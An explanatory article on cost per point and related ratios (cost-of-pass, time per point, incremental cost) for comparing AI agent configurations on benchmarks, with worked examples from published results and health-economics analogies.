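# Cost per point of score as a metric for comparing AI agent systems

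## What cost per point and time per point measure

Cost per point is the total cost of an AI agent's benchmark run divided by the run's score. A run that costs $20 and scores 50 comes out at $0.40 per point. Time per point is the time the run took divided by its score. Lower is better for both. Published comparisons often report the inverse, such as accuracy per dollar or tasks per hour, and the names of these metrics vary between papers.

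### Agents, benchmarks and scores

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and choosing each step based on the result of the last. A model on its own only produces text. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and determines when it stops. An evaluation of an agent therefore tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) includes more in what is being tested, such as the prompts, the stopping rule and the budget. On that view, a leaderboard score describes all of these parts together, and it supports a claim about the model alone only if the evaluators also varied the harness.

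Cost comparisons are between agent configurations, each consisting of one model run in one harness with a fixed reasoning effort and number of agents. Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem in text before it acts, and changing it affects score, time and cost. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of agents that operate a computer, therefore reports GPT-6 Astra at four reasoning settings as four entries, each with its own score, time and dollar cost.

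A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grader that scores each result. Under binary scoring, a task either passes or fails. *AutomationBench* (2026) uses this method. For example, if the task is to send an email, create one sales lead and update another, the grader checks the mailbox and lead records afterwards, and the agent earns a positive score only if it completed the task. Other benchmarks give partial credit. Anthropic's guide recommends this for tasks with several components, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done meaningfully better than one that fails immediately.

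A point is one unit of the benchmark's score, normally on a scale from 0 to 100. If tasks are equally weighted and scored pass or fail, a point is 1% of the tasks, or three completed tasks on a 300-task benchmark. With partial credit, a score of 40 may mean that the agent finished 40% of the tasks, or that it got 40% of the way through every task and finished none.

### From tokens to dollars

Most of an agent's recorded cost is the price of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Providers charge one price for input tokens and a higher one for output tokens. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, gives the usual formula for average cost per task, which multiplies each task's input tokens by the input price and its output tokens by the output price, adds the two, and averages the totals over all tasks.

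Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a run that uses two million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens costs $16 for input and $2 for output, or $18 in total. Such a high share of input is realistic. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that handle construction finance, about 97% of tokens were input, because the harness sends the whole growing record of the task back to the model at every step. The benchmark's token volume would cost about $12 at the list price of Claude Haiku 4.5, $35 at that of Sonnet 4.6 and $57 at that of Opus 4.8. So list prices alone can make one agent cost nearly five times as much as another that uses the same number of input and output tokens.

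Prices also change, which would make old and new leaderboard entries hard to compare. To avoid this, the toolkit behind *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of scientific research tasks, logs token use and converts it to cost with a frozen price list. It also applies the discounts providers give when a model rereads text they have already stored.

### The two ratios

Write C for the total spending on a benchmark run in dollars, T for the time it took and S for the score. Then:

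- cost per point = C / S, in dollars per point
- time per point = T / S, in minutes or hours per point
- points per dollar = S / C, and points per minute = S / T, for which higher is better

Inverting the ratio does not change the ranking of configurations. Whether C is the total for the run or the average per task does not affect the ranking either, since on a given benchmark the two differ by the same factor for every configuration, but it greatly changes the figure. A configuration that costs $1 per task and scores 50 on a 300-task benchmark has a cost per point of $6 using the total, or $0.02 using the average.

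Time can mean either wall-clock time, which runs from start to finish, or total agent time, which adds up the working time of all the agents. Ten agents that each work for an hour at the same time take one hour of wall-clock time and ten hours of total agent time.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports enough data to calculate both ratios for several configurations. The top scorer, GPT-5.5 in the ALE-Claw harness, reached 45.8% for $326 in about 51 hours of wall-clock time, or $7.12 and 1.1 hours per point. Opus 4.7 in the same harness scored 40.5% for $1,164, or $28.74 per point. The fastest configuration, Opus 4.6 in the Droid harness, scored 25.7% in 24 hours. Its 0.93 hours per point is slightly better than the top scorer's, although it scored 20 points less. At the other end, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code took 466 hours to reach 37.2%, or 12.5 hours per point.

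GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 on both score and cost. A system that does so always has the lower cost per point, so the ratio isn't needed to see which one won. The ratio matters more for Droid and ALE-Claw, because one configuration is faster and the other scores higher. Dividing time by score gives a ranking where the separate measures disagree.

### The ratios in published comparisons

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) proposed a framework called CLEAR (cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability) for judging agents in business use. Its cost measure, "cost-normalized accuracy", divides accuracy in percent by dollars per task, giving points per dollar. Mehta's stated purpose was to compare expensive, accurate agents fairly with cheaper ones. Six agents each attempted 300 tasks in areas such as customer support, data analysis and software development. The last column below converts the published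 figures into cost per point on total spending.

| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Cost per task | Accuracy per dollar | Cost per point, all 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-Tuned | 70.3 | $0.27 | 260.4 | $1.15 |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 68.7 | $0.31 | 221.6 | $1.35 |
| Plan-Execute | 71.9 | $1.24 | 58.0 | $5.17 |
| ToolFormer | 69.5 | $1.89 | 36.8 | $8.16 |
| ReAct-GPT4 | 72.3 | $2.87 | 25.2 | $11.91 |
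| Reflexion | 74.1 | $5.12 | 14.5 | $20.73 |

Reflexion, the most accurate agent, ranks last on cost per point because it criticises its own attempts and tries again, which takes many more calls to the model. A smaller open model that its developers had trained further for the domain ranks first. It scored 3.8 points less than Reflexion at about a nineteenth of the cost.

The order of the table is also the order of cost per task, cheapest first. Accuracy varies by less than a tenth between the worst agent and the best, while cost varies by a factor of 19, so dividing by accuracy barely affects the ranking. On any benchmark where scores are close together and costs are far apart, a table of accuracy per dollar will rank agents almost entirely by cost, even though it appears to reflect both.

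*MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses tokens and minutes in place of dollars. Its 178 tasks test whether an agent picks the right tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. It defines token efficiency as score per 1,000 output tokens and time efficiency as score per minute. The most efficient of the 11 models depended on the measure, with Qwen3-235B-instruct first on token efficiency and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first on time efficiency. GPT-5 was last on both. Token efficiency also omits token prices and input tokens, which can make up most of the tokens an agent uses. Liu and colleagues warn that network delays and regional differences may change the timings when others repeat the test.

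The score used in these ratios credits a task only if the agent made its tool calls in the right order, which includes making them at the same time where the reference solution does. GPT-5 made such calls one after another, so it scored zero on everyday tasks that needed two parallel calls, even though it chose the right tools 73.75% of the time. This lowered its score, and any extra time the sequential calls took lowered its score per minute further.

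*FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent example. It tests eight configurations of agents on 380 tasks. The agents review and then revise documents that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, mostly before an initial public offering. The score is the percentage of 6,099 requirements that the final documents meet, based on what the Commission's staff asked for in the real cases.

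| Configuration | Requirements met (%) | Total cost | Met per $100 | Met per agent hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek | 19.56 | $392 | 304.0 | 8.33 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini | 21.10 | $1,029 | 125.1 | 7.46 |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT | 21.99 | $1,353 | 99.1 | 7.30 |
| FilingLoop-Evolving, GPT | 27.96 | $2,519 | 67.7 | 3.63 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Opus | 23.74 | $2,328 | 62.2 | 6.80 |
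| FilingLoop-Fixed, GPT | 24.28 | $2,380 | 62.2 | 3.25 |
| Codex, GPT | 22.13 | $3,499 | 38.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 21.18 | $3,713 | 34.8 | 1.86 |

The DeepSeek configuration ranks first on both ratios but has the lowest score of the eight. The configuration with the highest score, which updates its own written guidance between batches of tasks, meets less than a quarter as many requirements per dollar. Its cost per point is about $90, compared with about $20 for DeepSeek. Cost again explains most of the ranking, but the top scorer ranks fourth despite being only the sixth cheapest, because it meets many more requirements.

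Up to 16 tasks ran at once, so the hours here measure total agent time, not how long anyone waited for a result. They can separate systems that cost the same per requirement. FilingLoop-Fixed and mini-SWE-agent with Opus tie at 62.2 requirements per $100, but mini-SWE-agent completes about twice as many per hour. Zhang and colleagues do not treat DeepSeek's lead as a reason to recommend it, and write that efficiency and coverage "must therefore be considered jointly".

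Coding shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) calculated cost-of-pass, which is cost divided by pass rate, for four configurations. The cheapest configuration had the lowest cost-of-pass, although it was also the least accurate.

### Why put cost in the comparison, and why in one number

A ranking by score alone can mislead because people can raise an agent's score by spending more money. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes each agent by a curve that shows its score at different budgets of money, tokens or time. The score alone is a fair summary if the curve flattens early, but if the curve keeps climbing, the score means little without knowing how much money went into it, because a weaker agent with a large budget may outscore a stronger one with a small budget.

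Buyers have a more practical reason to look at cost, because agents with similar scores can differ widely in price. Following a 2024 call by Kapoor and colleagues for evaluations that control for cost, Mehta reported that agents of similar accuracy ranged from $0.10 to $5.00 per task. In *OmicsBench* (2026), which tests agents on bioinformatics studies, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 12 times as much as MiniMax-M3, and its mean score was only 0.01 higher. The paper concludes that choosing an agent for such work is as much an economic question as one of capability. *AutomationBench* lists cost beside score because the score doesn't capture wasted work. An agent that updates a record five times when once would do leaves the same end state and gets the same score, so the extra updates show up only in the cost.

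A third motive is to measure intelligence, which ARC Prize regards as partly the ability to solve problems with few resources. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which ranks systems on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, therefore plots score against cost per task. On this view, an expensive solution is weaker evidence of intelligence even if the budget allows it.

Evaluators can report score and cost without a ratio, either side by side, as *AutomationBench* does, or on a plot, as ARC Prize does. But a single figure always produces a winner, which readers often can't pick out from two columns. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) makes this case for its own composite score by comparing it to ENERGY STAR, the American energy rating for buildings, which reduces a complicated question to a number that a non-technical reader can act on. Cost per point is even simpler because it takes only two numbers,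 which evaluators often publish anyway, and it seems to let everyone avoid deciding what a point is worth.

A configuration that scores 40 for $4 and one that scores 80 for $8 have the same cost per point. The metric therefore assumes that doubling the score is worth exactly twice the money, on every benchmark and for every buyer. Some buyers may agree with that exchange rate, but the metric applies it whether or not they do.

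Amazon's model Ergo, launched in December 2026, scored 65.4 on the company's internal software engineering test, taking 14.3 minutes and costing $1.41 per task (Amazon, 2026). It beat a Chinese competitor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on all three measures, as Kimi scored 58.6 in 21.7 minutes at $1.58. The choice between Ergo and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which scored 85.3, is harder. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that, according to Amazon's cloud division, Ergo did the tasks at a tenth of Opus's cost and about 3.5 times as fast. Opus therefore costs nearly eight times as much per point and takes 2.7 times as long per point. But Ergo fails more than a third of the tasks, while Opus fails about a seventh. The Rundown AI advises buyers to compare the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review, and notes that Ergo's lower pass rate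 could reduce the savings.

### Three agents

A made-up example keeps the arithmetic simple. Three agents run the same benchmark:

| Agent | Score | Total cost | Cost per point | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $4 | $0.10 | 10 |
| B | 70 | $14 | $0.20 | 5 |
| C | 80 | $40 | $0.50 | 2 |

*Frontier3DBench* (2026), which has coding agents build three-dimensional objects and scenes, reports results for three models in which higher scores came with higher costs both per task and per point. Luna scored 48.56 at about $0.27 per task, DeepSeek 57.45 at $0.45 and Sol 66.02 at $1.01. Dividing cost per task by score gives 0.56, 0.78 and 1.53 cents per point, although DeepSeek's cost is a lower bound because its usage records are incomplete.

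A's cost per point is half of B's and a fifth of C's, but A misses 60 of the 100 points, while B misses 30 and C misses 20. Whether A is the best choice depends largely on whether a buyer who wants some of those 60 points can get them by paying to run A again.

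## Cost per success, the case where the ratio has an exact meaning

Suppose that agent A scored 40 on 100 pass-or-fail tasks, with a 40% chance of success on each. The run cost $4, or $0.04 per attempt. A buyer who reruns A on the 60 failed tasks spends another $2.40 and can expect 24 more successes, for a total of 64 at $6.40. After a third and a fourth round, the total is about 87 successes for $8.70. A's cost per point is still $0.10. Agent C scored 80 and cost $40, so A now has the higher score and the lower cost.

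In this case, cost per point is the actual price a buyer pays, on average, for one more success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) worked out this version of the ratio for language models in *Cost-of-Pass*. They named it cost-of-pass and defined it as the expected cost of getting one correct solution.

### Deriving the ratio

Write c for the cost of one attempt and R for its probability of success. The buyer always pays for the first attempt. A second is necessary only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − R, and a third only if both fail, which has probability (1 − R)². The expected number of attempts is therefore

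1 + (1 − R) + (1 − R)² + … = 1/R

and the expected cost of a success is c/R. An agent that charges $2 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $8 per success.

On a benchmark of N pass-or-fail tasks, a run costs N × c and the score is 100 × R. Cost per point is N/100 times cost per success, so the two metrics always rank configurations in the same order.

The idea comes from economics, where Michael Farrell in 1957 compared producers' costs with the lowest possible cost of making the same output. Later economists extended the theory to producers whose output varies by chance. Erol and colleagues treat a language model as a producer of this kind, because it can answer the same prompt correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

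The derivation holds only under these conditions:

- Each attempt either passes or fails.
- Every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before.
- The buyer can recognise a success at no cost.
- The buyer can keep trying until one arrives.
- A failed attempt does no harm beyond its own price.

### The cheapest solver for each problem

Cost per success describes a single model. To estimate what it costs to solve a problem by any available means, Erol and colleagues take the cheapest option among a set of models and a human expert, then average over problems. They call this the frontier cost-of-pass. It is always finite because they assume a qualified expert gets the answer right.

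They estimated the expert's price from wages and typical solving times. A problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, takes about 12 minutes, which costs $9 to $20 at $45 to $100 an hour. A graduate-level science question from the GPQA Diamond dataset costs about $58. Adding two two-digit numbers costs one or two cents.

The study covered ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025. Each model made eight attempts at each problem, with up to 128 problems from each of six datasets. Cheap, lightweight models had the lowest cost per success on simple arithmetic, and larger models did better than them on questions that required knowledge. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did best on competition mathematics despite their higher prices. As new models appeared, the frontier cost halved about every 2.6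 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME. Much stronger models have since replaced all ten, so the rankings are out of date.

Erol and colleagues also tested running a model three or four times and taking the most common answer. This did not lower the frontier cost on any of the six datasets. It can raise accuracy, but it multiplies the cost of each answer by three or four.

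### Tasks the agent can never solve

If R is zero for a task, c/R is infinite, and no number of retries will produce a success. A benchmark average can hide this because successes on other tasks keep the overall ratio finite.

Cost per success leaves out the cost of handling failures, which can be large enough to change which model is cheaper. On AIME, GPT-4o mini cost about $0.0006 per attempt and got 14.6% of its answers right, while OpenAI's o3-mini cost about $0.02 and got 77.1% right. Dividing average cost by average accuracy gives 0.4 cents per success for GPT-4o mini and 2.6 cents for o3-mini, so the weaker model looks almost seven times cheaper. But if an expert has to solve the problems the model cannot, the average cost per problem is $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with o3-mini. At $20 per problem for the expert, these averages imply that GPT-4o mini failed on 22 of the 30 problems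 and o3-mini on three.

However, eight failures do not prove that a task is impossible. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails eight times in a row 43% of the time, so some of the infinite costs in such a study may be finite but large.

The model with the lowest cost per success can still fail most tasks. In *Efficient Agents*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used cost per success to design an agent for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps of reasoning and tool use. Of the six models they tried, the small open model Qwen3-30B-A3B had the lowest overall cost per success, at $0.13, but it answered only 17.6% of the questions correctly. It answered none correctly at the hardest of GAIA's three levels, so its cost per success there was infinite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 61.8% correctly overall, at $3.54 per success.

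Minimising cost per success would have meant building the agent on Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each component, the team instead chose the option with the lowest cost per success among those that did not substantially reduce accuracy. This led them to GPT-4.1, a limit of eight steps and a simple memory of past actions and observations. They left out a technique that samples several possible actions at each step and keeps the best. Sampling four candidates had raised accuracy by only 0.6 points and increased cost per success from $0.98 to $1.28.

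The finished agent cost $0.285 per attempt, compared with $0.398 for OWL, an open-source agent. Its accuracy was 51.5%, slightly below OWL's 53.3%. Its cost per success was therefore $0.55, about 26% lower than OWL's $0.75. The abstract of *Efficient Agents* gives the improvement in cost-of-pass as 28.4%, but that is the reduction in cost per attempt. The two percentages are close because the agents had similar accuracy.

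### When some tasks are harder than others

Agent A's retries worked so well because every task was equally hard for it. At the opposite extreme, A always solves the same 40 tasks and never the other 60. Each round of retries costs $2.40 and adds no points, so cost per point rises from $0.10 to $0.16 after the first round of retries and $0.22 after the second. The first run gives the same result in both cases, 40 points for $4.

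Huang (2026) proved in *The Retry Tax* that, if attempts at a given task are independent and all cost the same, retrying failures leaves the average cost per success unchanged only when every task has the same chance of success. If the chances differ, the average rises because the easy tasks succeed early and the hard ones remain.

Huang's example has equal numbers of tasks with success chances of 90% and 10%, and each attempt costs c. One attempt at each task completes half of them, at a cost of 2c per success. Of the tasks that failed, 90% are hard ones. Retrying all the failed tasks once raises completion to 59% and average spending to 1.5c per task, so the cost per success rises to about 2.54c. If every task had a 50% chance of success, the second attempt would raise completion to 75% for the same money, and the cost per success would stay at 2c.

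To measure the effect on real agents, Huang took benchmark runs that other researchers had repeated several times and calculated what retrying would have cost. One set came from OpenHands, a coding harness, running GPT-5 on 500 software tasks. A single attempt completed 59.7% of them at $0.70 per success. Four attempts completed 70.0% at $1.32 per success. If all the tasks had been equally hard, four attempts would have completed about 97%, still at $0.70 per success. Each additional success cost about $3.02 on the second attempt, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth. For agents handling airline and telecom customer service, cost per success rose less, by about 24%.

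Other evidence also suggests that failures tend to fall on the same tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes tests that varied the numbers in mathematics questions. A small share of the inputs caused most of the failures. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, each model attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. Depending on the model, five to eight tasks never fully passed.

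*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if enough tasks have success chances near zero, the share still unsolved after k attempts eventually shrinks only as a power of k. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes how many more attempts this requires. If the unsolved share falls in proportion to 1/√k, for example, halving it takes four times as many attempts, and halving it again takes sixteen times as many as at the start.

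Retries also help some agents more than others. The four leading agents in *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can repair security flaws, were within three points of each other on a single attempt. Within four attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved 72.8% of the 250 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 79.2%. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent. It solved 138 tasks on every attempt and 44 on only some, while Opus 5.5 solved 132 on every attempt and 66 on only some. Opus 5.5 therefore had more failures that a retry could fix, a difference that cost per success from a single run can't show.

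c/R stays exact even when difficulty varies if a company wants as many solved tasks as possible and doesn't care which. The company can drop each failure and move on to a new task, and if the new tasks come from the same mix, the average chance of success doesn't fall. This might suit someone searching a long list of businesses for sales leads, but it won't suit someone who needs a particular bug fixed.

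### Two half-finished jobs

With partial credit, points no longer correspond to successes. Suppose one agent prepares half of each of two tax returns, while another completes one return and doesn't start the other. Both score 50, and if both charge $10, both cost $0.20 per point. But only the second agent's client has a return to file. Running the first agent again doesn't help if it stops at the same place each time, and its half-finished returns are useful only if a person or another agent can finish them.

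Wang and Huang (2026) provide data on both measures in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*. They ran five harnesses on 18 tasks with four small models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Each task required a set of files, such as a report or a cleaned dataset, and a program checked their contents and gave partial credit.

With the smallest model, the harness OpenCode averaged 2.4 minutes per run and scored 11.2 out of 100. Another harness, pi, took about 5.3 minutes and scored 17.2. OpenCode was therefore faster per point, at 0.21 minutes compared with 0.31 for pi. But pi produced a complete set of files on three tasks and OpenCode never did, so OpenCode's time per complete set was infinite.

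The widest finite gap appeared with a 3.7-billion-parameter model. OpenCode needed 195 minutes of running time per complete set, while Mingbird, the fastest harness, needed six. OpenCode's average run was only about four times as long as Mingbird's. The rest of the 32-fold difference arose because OpenCode completed sets less often. The published times imply that it completed about two, compared with Mingbird's 15.

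Wang and Huang built Mingbird themselves, for small models like these. The gap was far smaller with the largest of the four models, at 11 minutes against five. When they repeated Mingbird's runs with that model, 15 of the 18 scores were identical, so retrying a failed task would rarely have helped. Minutes per complete set is an average over the whole benchmark, and a user who needs one particular task completed might never get it.

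### Recognising a success

A buyer who retries until success has to be able to tell when a run has succeeded. The agent's own signal that it has finished is a poor guide. In the five-harness study, 127 of 357 usable runs left none of the required files, yet 85 of those 127 ended normally. Automated grading can also give wrong work too high a score. Two reviewers examined 34 of the runs with perfect scores, and both independently judged the content wrong in eight of them.

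Erol and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in their own metric with an extreme case. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B, a cheap model, to answer multiple-choice questions at random. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so a success costs four times as much as a guess. On GPQA Diamond this came to $0.0002 per question. The best result from a model that tried to answer the questions was $8.07, which includes paying the expert for questions the model never got right.

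The guesser wins because the benchmark has an answer key. A buyer without one can't tell which quarter of the guesser's answers are correct. Paying someone to identify a correct one may cost more than the answers did, and c should include that payment.

Coding suits the metric better when a good set of tests already exists, because the agent can run them after each attempt. A legal memo or market analysis usually has no such tests.

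### Limits on retries, and failures that do harm

An agent that charges $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs $1 per success, and so does one that charges $0.90 and succeeds 90% of the time. If a deadline allows only one attempt, the buyer has a 10% chance of getting a result from the first agent and a 90% chance from the second. With three attempts, the chances are 27% and 99.9%.

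The cheaper agent is riskier even without a deadline. It has a 12% chance of needing more than 20 attempts and therefore costing more than $2, compared with a 1% chance of costing more than $2 for the other agent. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that expected cost does not reflect such differences in risk.

Some failures also do damage that a retry can't undo. Huang's model restores the original files before every new attempt, which is easy for code in a test environment but impossible for an agent that has emailed the wrong customer. Erol and colleagues give the example of a misbooked airline ticket, where the loss could far exceed the price of the tokens. In such cases, c/R understates the cost of an unreliable agent unless the buyer adds the expected damage.

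### How strict the bar should be

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a pass. *Taming Scylla* (Villmow, 2026) uses cost-of-pass to compare ways of setting up the coding agent Claude Code. Three language models score each result from 0 to 1, and 0.60 or more is a pass, defined as work that needs only minor changes. In a trial on a trivial programming task, seven set-ups scored between 0.943 and 0.983 and cost between $0.065 and $0.247. All seven pass at 0.60, so the cost per success of each is what it cost to run. If the pass mark were 1.00, all seven would fail and their cost per success would be infinite.

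The choice matters more on long professional tasks. In the AA-Briefcase benchmark, agents produce financial models, board presentations and other documents from hundreds of emails, messages and company files. Graders check each of the 91 tasks against a list of criteria and also compare the quality of analysis and presentation between models. According to *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Claude Fable 5 had the highest overall result in June 2026, but it cost more than $31 per task and met every criterion on only 3% of tasks.

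Dividing the cost per task by the success rate gives roughly $1,000 per fully successful task. Artificial Analysis (2026) also estimated that the model would take about 28.5 minutes per task, or about 16 hours per full success. A buyer who could use every document the model produced would pay $31 for each, so the definition of success alone changes the price by a factor of more than 30.

The $1,000 figure describes a single point in time. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at $22.30 per task, without explaining the change. At that price, the cost per success would be about $740 if the 3% success rate still held. Claude Opus 5 ranked higher and cost $17.79 per task. By December 2026, several newer models had overtaken both on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*.

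The company's version of a legal benchmark made by Harvey, a legal AI firm, is even stricter. Work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an important claim that the source documents don't support. A lawyer might well insist on that rule, while someone who wants a first draft to edit could accept a lower standard and pay much less per success.

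A buyer also couldn't count on getting a particular AA-Briefcase task done for $1,000. At launch there were 31 tasks on which no model scored above 50%, and paying for more attempts is unlikely to produce complete results on tasks like these.

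## Average cost and the cost of further points

Cost per point is an average over a whole run, so it doesn't show what the last few points cost or what the next few would cost. In the ideal case of retries, each further success costs the same as the average. In most published results, further points cost more, often many times more, and their cost determines whether a better agent is worth paying for.

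### Equal ratios lie on one line

On a graph with cost on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis, the slope of the line from the origin to a configuration is its score divided by its cost, or its points per dollar. All configurations with the same cost per point therefore lie on one straight line through the origin, and a steeper line means a lower cost per point. Agent A, which scored 40 for $4, is on the same line as an agent that scores 20 for $2 or one that scores 1 for $0.10, because each costs $0.10 per point.

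*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports three configurations whose costs and scores lie almost on one line. The benchmark's 152 public tasks come from projects that professionals had already completed, and the graders give partial credit.

| Configuration | Score | Total cost | Cost per point | Tasks fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, MiniMax M2.7 | about 13.5 | $29 | $2.15 | 5.9% |
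| OpenClaw, MIMO v2.5 | about 22.7 | $51 | $2.25 | 8.6% |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 38.5 | $87 | $2.26 | 20.4% |

The MiniMax and MIMO scores here are averages over the benchmark's three difficulty tiers, weighted by number of tasks.

Three runs of MiniMax cost about as much as one run of Composer. They are probably worth less, because repeated runs tend to fail on the same tasks, so their points generally don't add up. On the 38 hardest tasks, MiniMax scored 1.3 out of 100, compared with 8.8 for Composer.

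Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, measured how much repeated runs add. Their agents read a plain-language description of what a program should do and wrote a test for it without seeing its code. The researchers then planted small faults in the program. A test is adequate if it passes on the correct program and catches every planted fault that the developers' own test catches.

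In one run, the coding agent Codex with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote adequate tests for 36.2% of the requirements in a repeated sample. Taking the best of three runs raised this to 44.8%. It would have risen to 74% if every requirement had been equally hard and the runs independent. Tripling the cost therefore produced only 24% more adequate tests, so each one cost about 2.4 times as much on average. Even that gain depended on the benchmark's evaluator choosing the best of the three, which a buyer without the developers' tests couldn't do.

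### The price of an extra point

Incremental cost is the extra spending divided by the extra points when a buyer moves from one configuration to a better one:

incremental cost = (C₂ − C₁) / (S₂ − S₁)

On a graph of cost and score, the cost of each further point depends on the slope of the line between the two configurations, while the average cost per point depends on the slope of the line from the origin to a single configuration.

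The measure comes from health economics, where it is called the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices* (1977) proposed setting medical priorities by the ratio of net costs to net health benefits. The best-known illustration is a 1975 article by Neuhauser and Lewicki on screening for bowel cancer. Baker (1999) sets it out step by step in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*. At the time, the American Cancer Society recommended testing for blood in the stool six times. The example assumes that 72 of 10,000 people have cancer and that each test detects 11 out of 12 cancers.

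| Tests | Cancers found | Total cost | Average cost per cancer | Cost per additional cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | $77,550 | $1,175 | $1,175 |
| 2 | 71.5 | $107,756 | $1,507 | $5,492 |
| 3 | 71.9583 | $130,283 | $1,811 | $49,150 |
| 4 | 71.9965 | $148,217 | $2,059 | $469,545 |
| 5 | 71.9997 | $163,255 | $2,267 | $4.7 million |
| 6 | 72.0000 | $175,749 | $2,441 | $47.1 million |

Six tests cost about twice as much per cancer found as one test, but the sixth test alone costs $47 million per additional cancer found, because it adds $12,494 in cost and finds only 0.0003 more cancers. According to Baker, the American Cancer Society reduced its recommended number of tests after the article came out.

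The repeat tests in this example are independent, and each has the same chance of detecting a cancer. The same conditions kept the cost per success constant for retries. Here the cost rises because a doctor can't tell a missed cancer from a healthy patient, so everyone who tests negative has to take the next test. The second round covers more than 9,000 people to find six remaining cancers. An agent that searches code for security flaws has a similar problem. A file in which it found nothing may be clean or may contain a flaw it missed, so a second pass has to cover all such files.

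Average ratios have also misled researchers. Bolin and colleagues (1999) compared ways of screening Australians for bowel cancer and considered a method worthwhile if, relative to existing practice, it cost less than about 65,000 Australian dollars per year of life gained. Graves, McKinnon and colleagues (2005), in *Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening*, recalculated the results in incremental terms. Colonoscopy every ten years had passed at $44,438 per year of life, but barium X-rays every five years saved slightly more years of life for $17 million less.

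X-rays every three years also cost less than the limit, at $45,283 per year of life gained. But each additional year of life gained by having X-rays every three years instead of every five cost $80,616, well above the limit. These figures assume that a cancer is detectable and curable for ten years.

### What a point has to be worth

For the three example agents, moving from A to B adds 30 points for $10, or $0.33 per extra point. Moving from B to C adds 10 points for $26, or $2.60 per extra point. If one point is worth v dollars to the buyer, the net value of a run with score S and cost C is v × S − C.

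| Value of one point | Net value of A | Net value of B | Net value of C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | −$2 | −$10.50 | −$36 | none |
| $0.20 | $4 | $0 | −$24 | A |
| $1 | $36 | $56 | $40 | B |
| $5 | $196 | $336 | $360 | C |

If a point is worth less than $0.10 to the buyer, none of the systems is worth running. A is the best choice between $0.10 and $0.33, B between $0.33 and $2.60, and C above that. A has the lowest cost per point, at $0.10. The buyer can use this figure to decide whether A is better than nothing, but not to decide when B or C is better than A.

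Few buyers could put an exact value on a point, but they only need to know whether it is worth more or less to them than a threshold. A firm that would otherwise pay someone $5 to do the work behind each missing point should choose C, and it would make the same choice at $3 or $50. METR's list of capability metrics includes a score adjusted for spending in this way.

An agent may be the wrong choice however much a point is worth, even if no single rival beats it on both score and cost. Suppose agent D scores 50 for $12. Its ten extra points over A cost $0.80 each, but the next 20 points, up to B, cost only $0.10 each. Anyone willing to pay $0.80 a point for D would gain more by choosing B. Health economists call this extended dominance, and Graves and colleagues removed such options before calculating incremental costs between the remaining ones.

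### Incremental costs in published results

GPT-5.5 in the benchmark team's ALE-Claw harness had the top score in *Agents' Last Exam*, 45.8% for $326. Composer scored 38.5% for $87, and Claude Code with Fable 5 scored 40.5% for $2,402, or $59 per point.

Moving from Composer to ALE-Claw costs $239 more for 7.3 more points, or about $33 per extra point, which is more than 14 times Composer's average cost per point. However much a point is worth, these results don't justify choosing Fable 5, because ALE-Claw scored higher for about a seventh of the price. Cursor with GPT-5.5, which scored 39.6% for $180, is an example of extended dominance, because its extra points over Composer cost about $85 each, while the remaining points up to ALE-Claw cost about $24 each.

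Whether $33 is expensive depends on the work. ALE-Claw fully passed 23.0% of the tasks and Composer 20.4%, a difference of about four tasks, so each additional finished task cost around $60. The experts who contributed tasks had spent days or weeks on the original projects, so $60 is cheap compared with professional wages for that work. However, the four-task difference could be partly luck.

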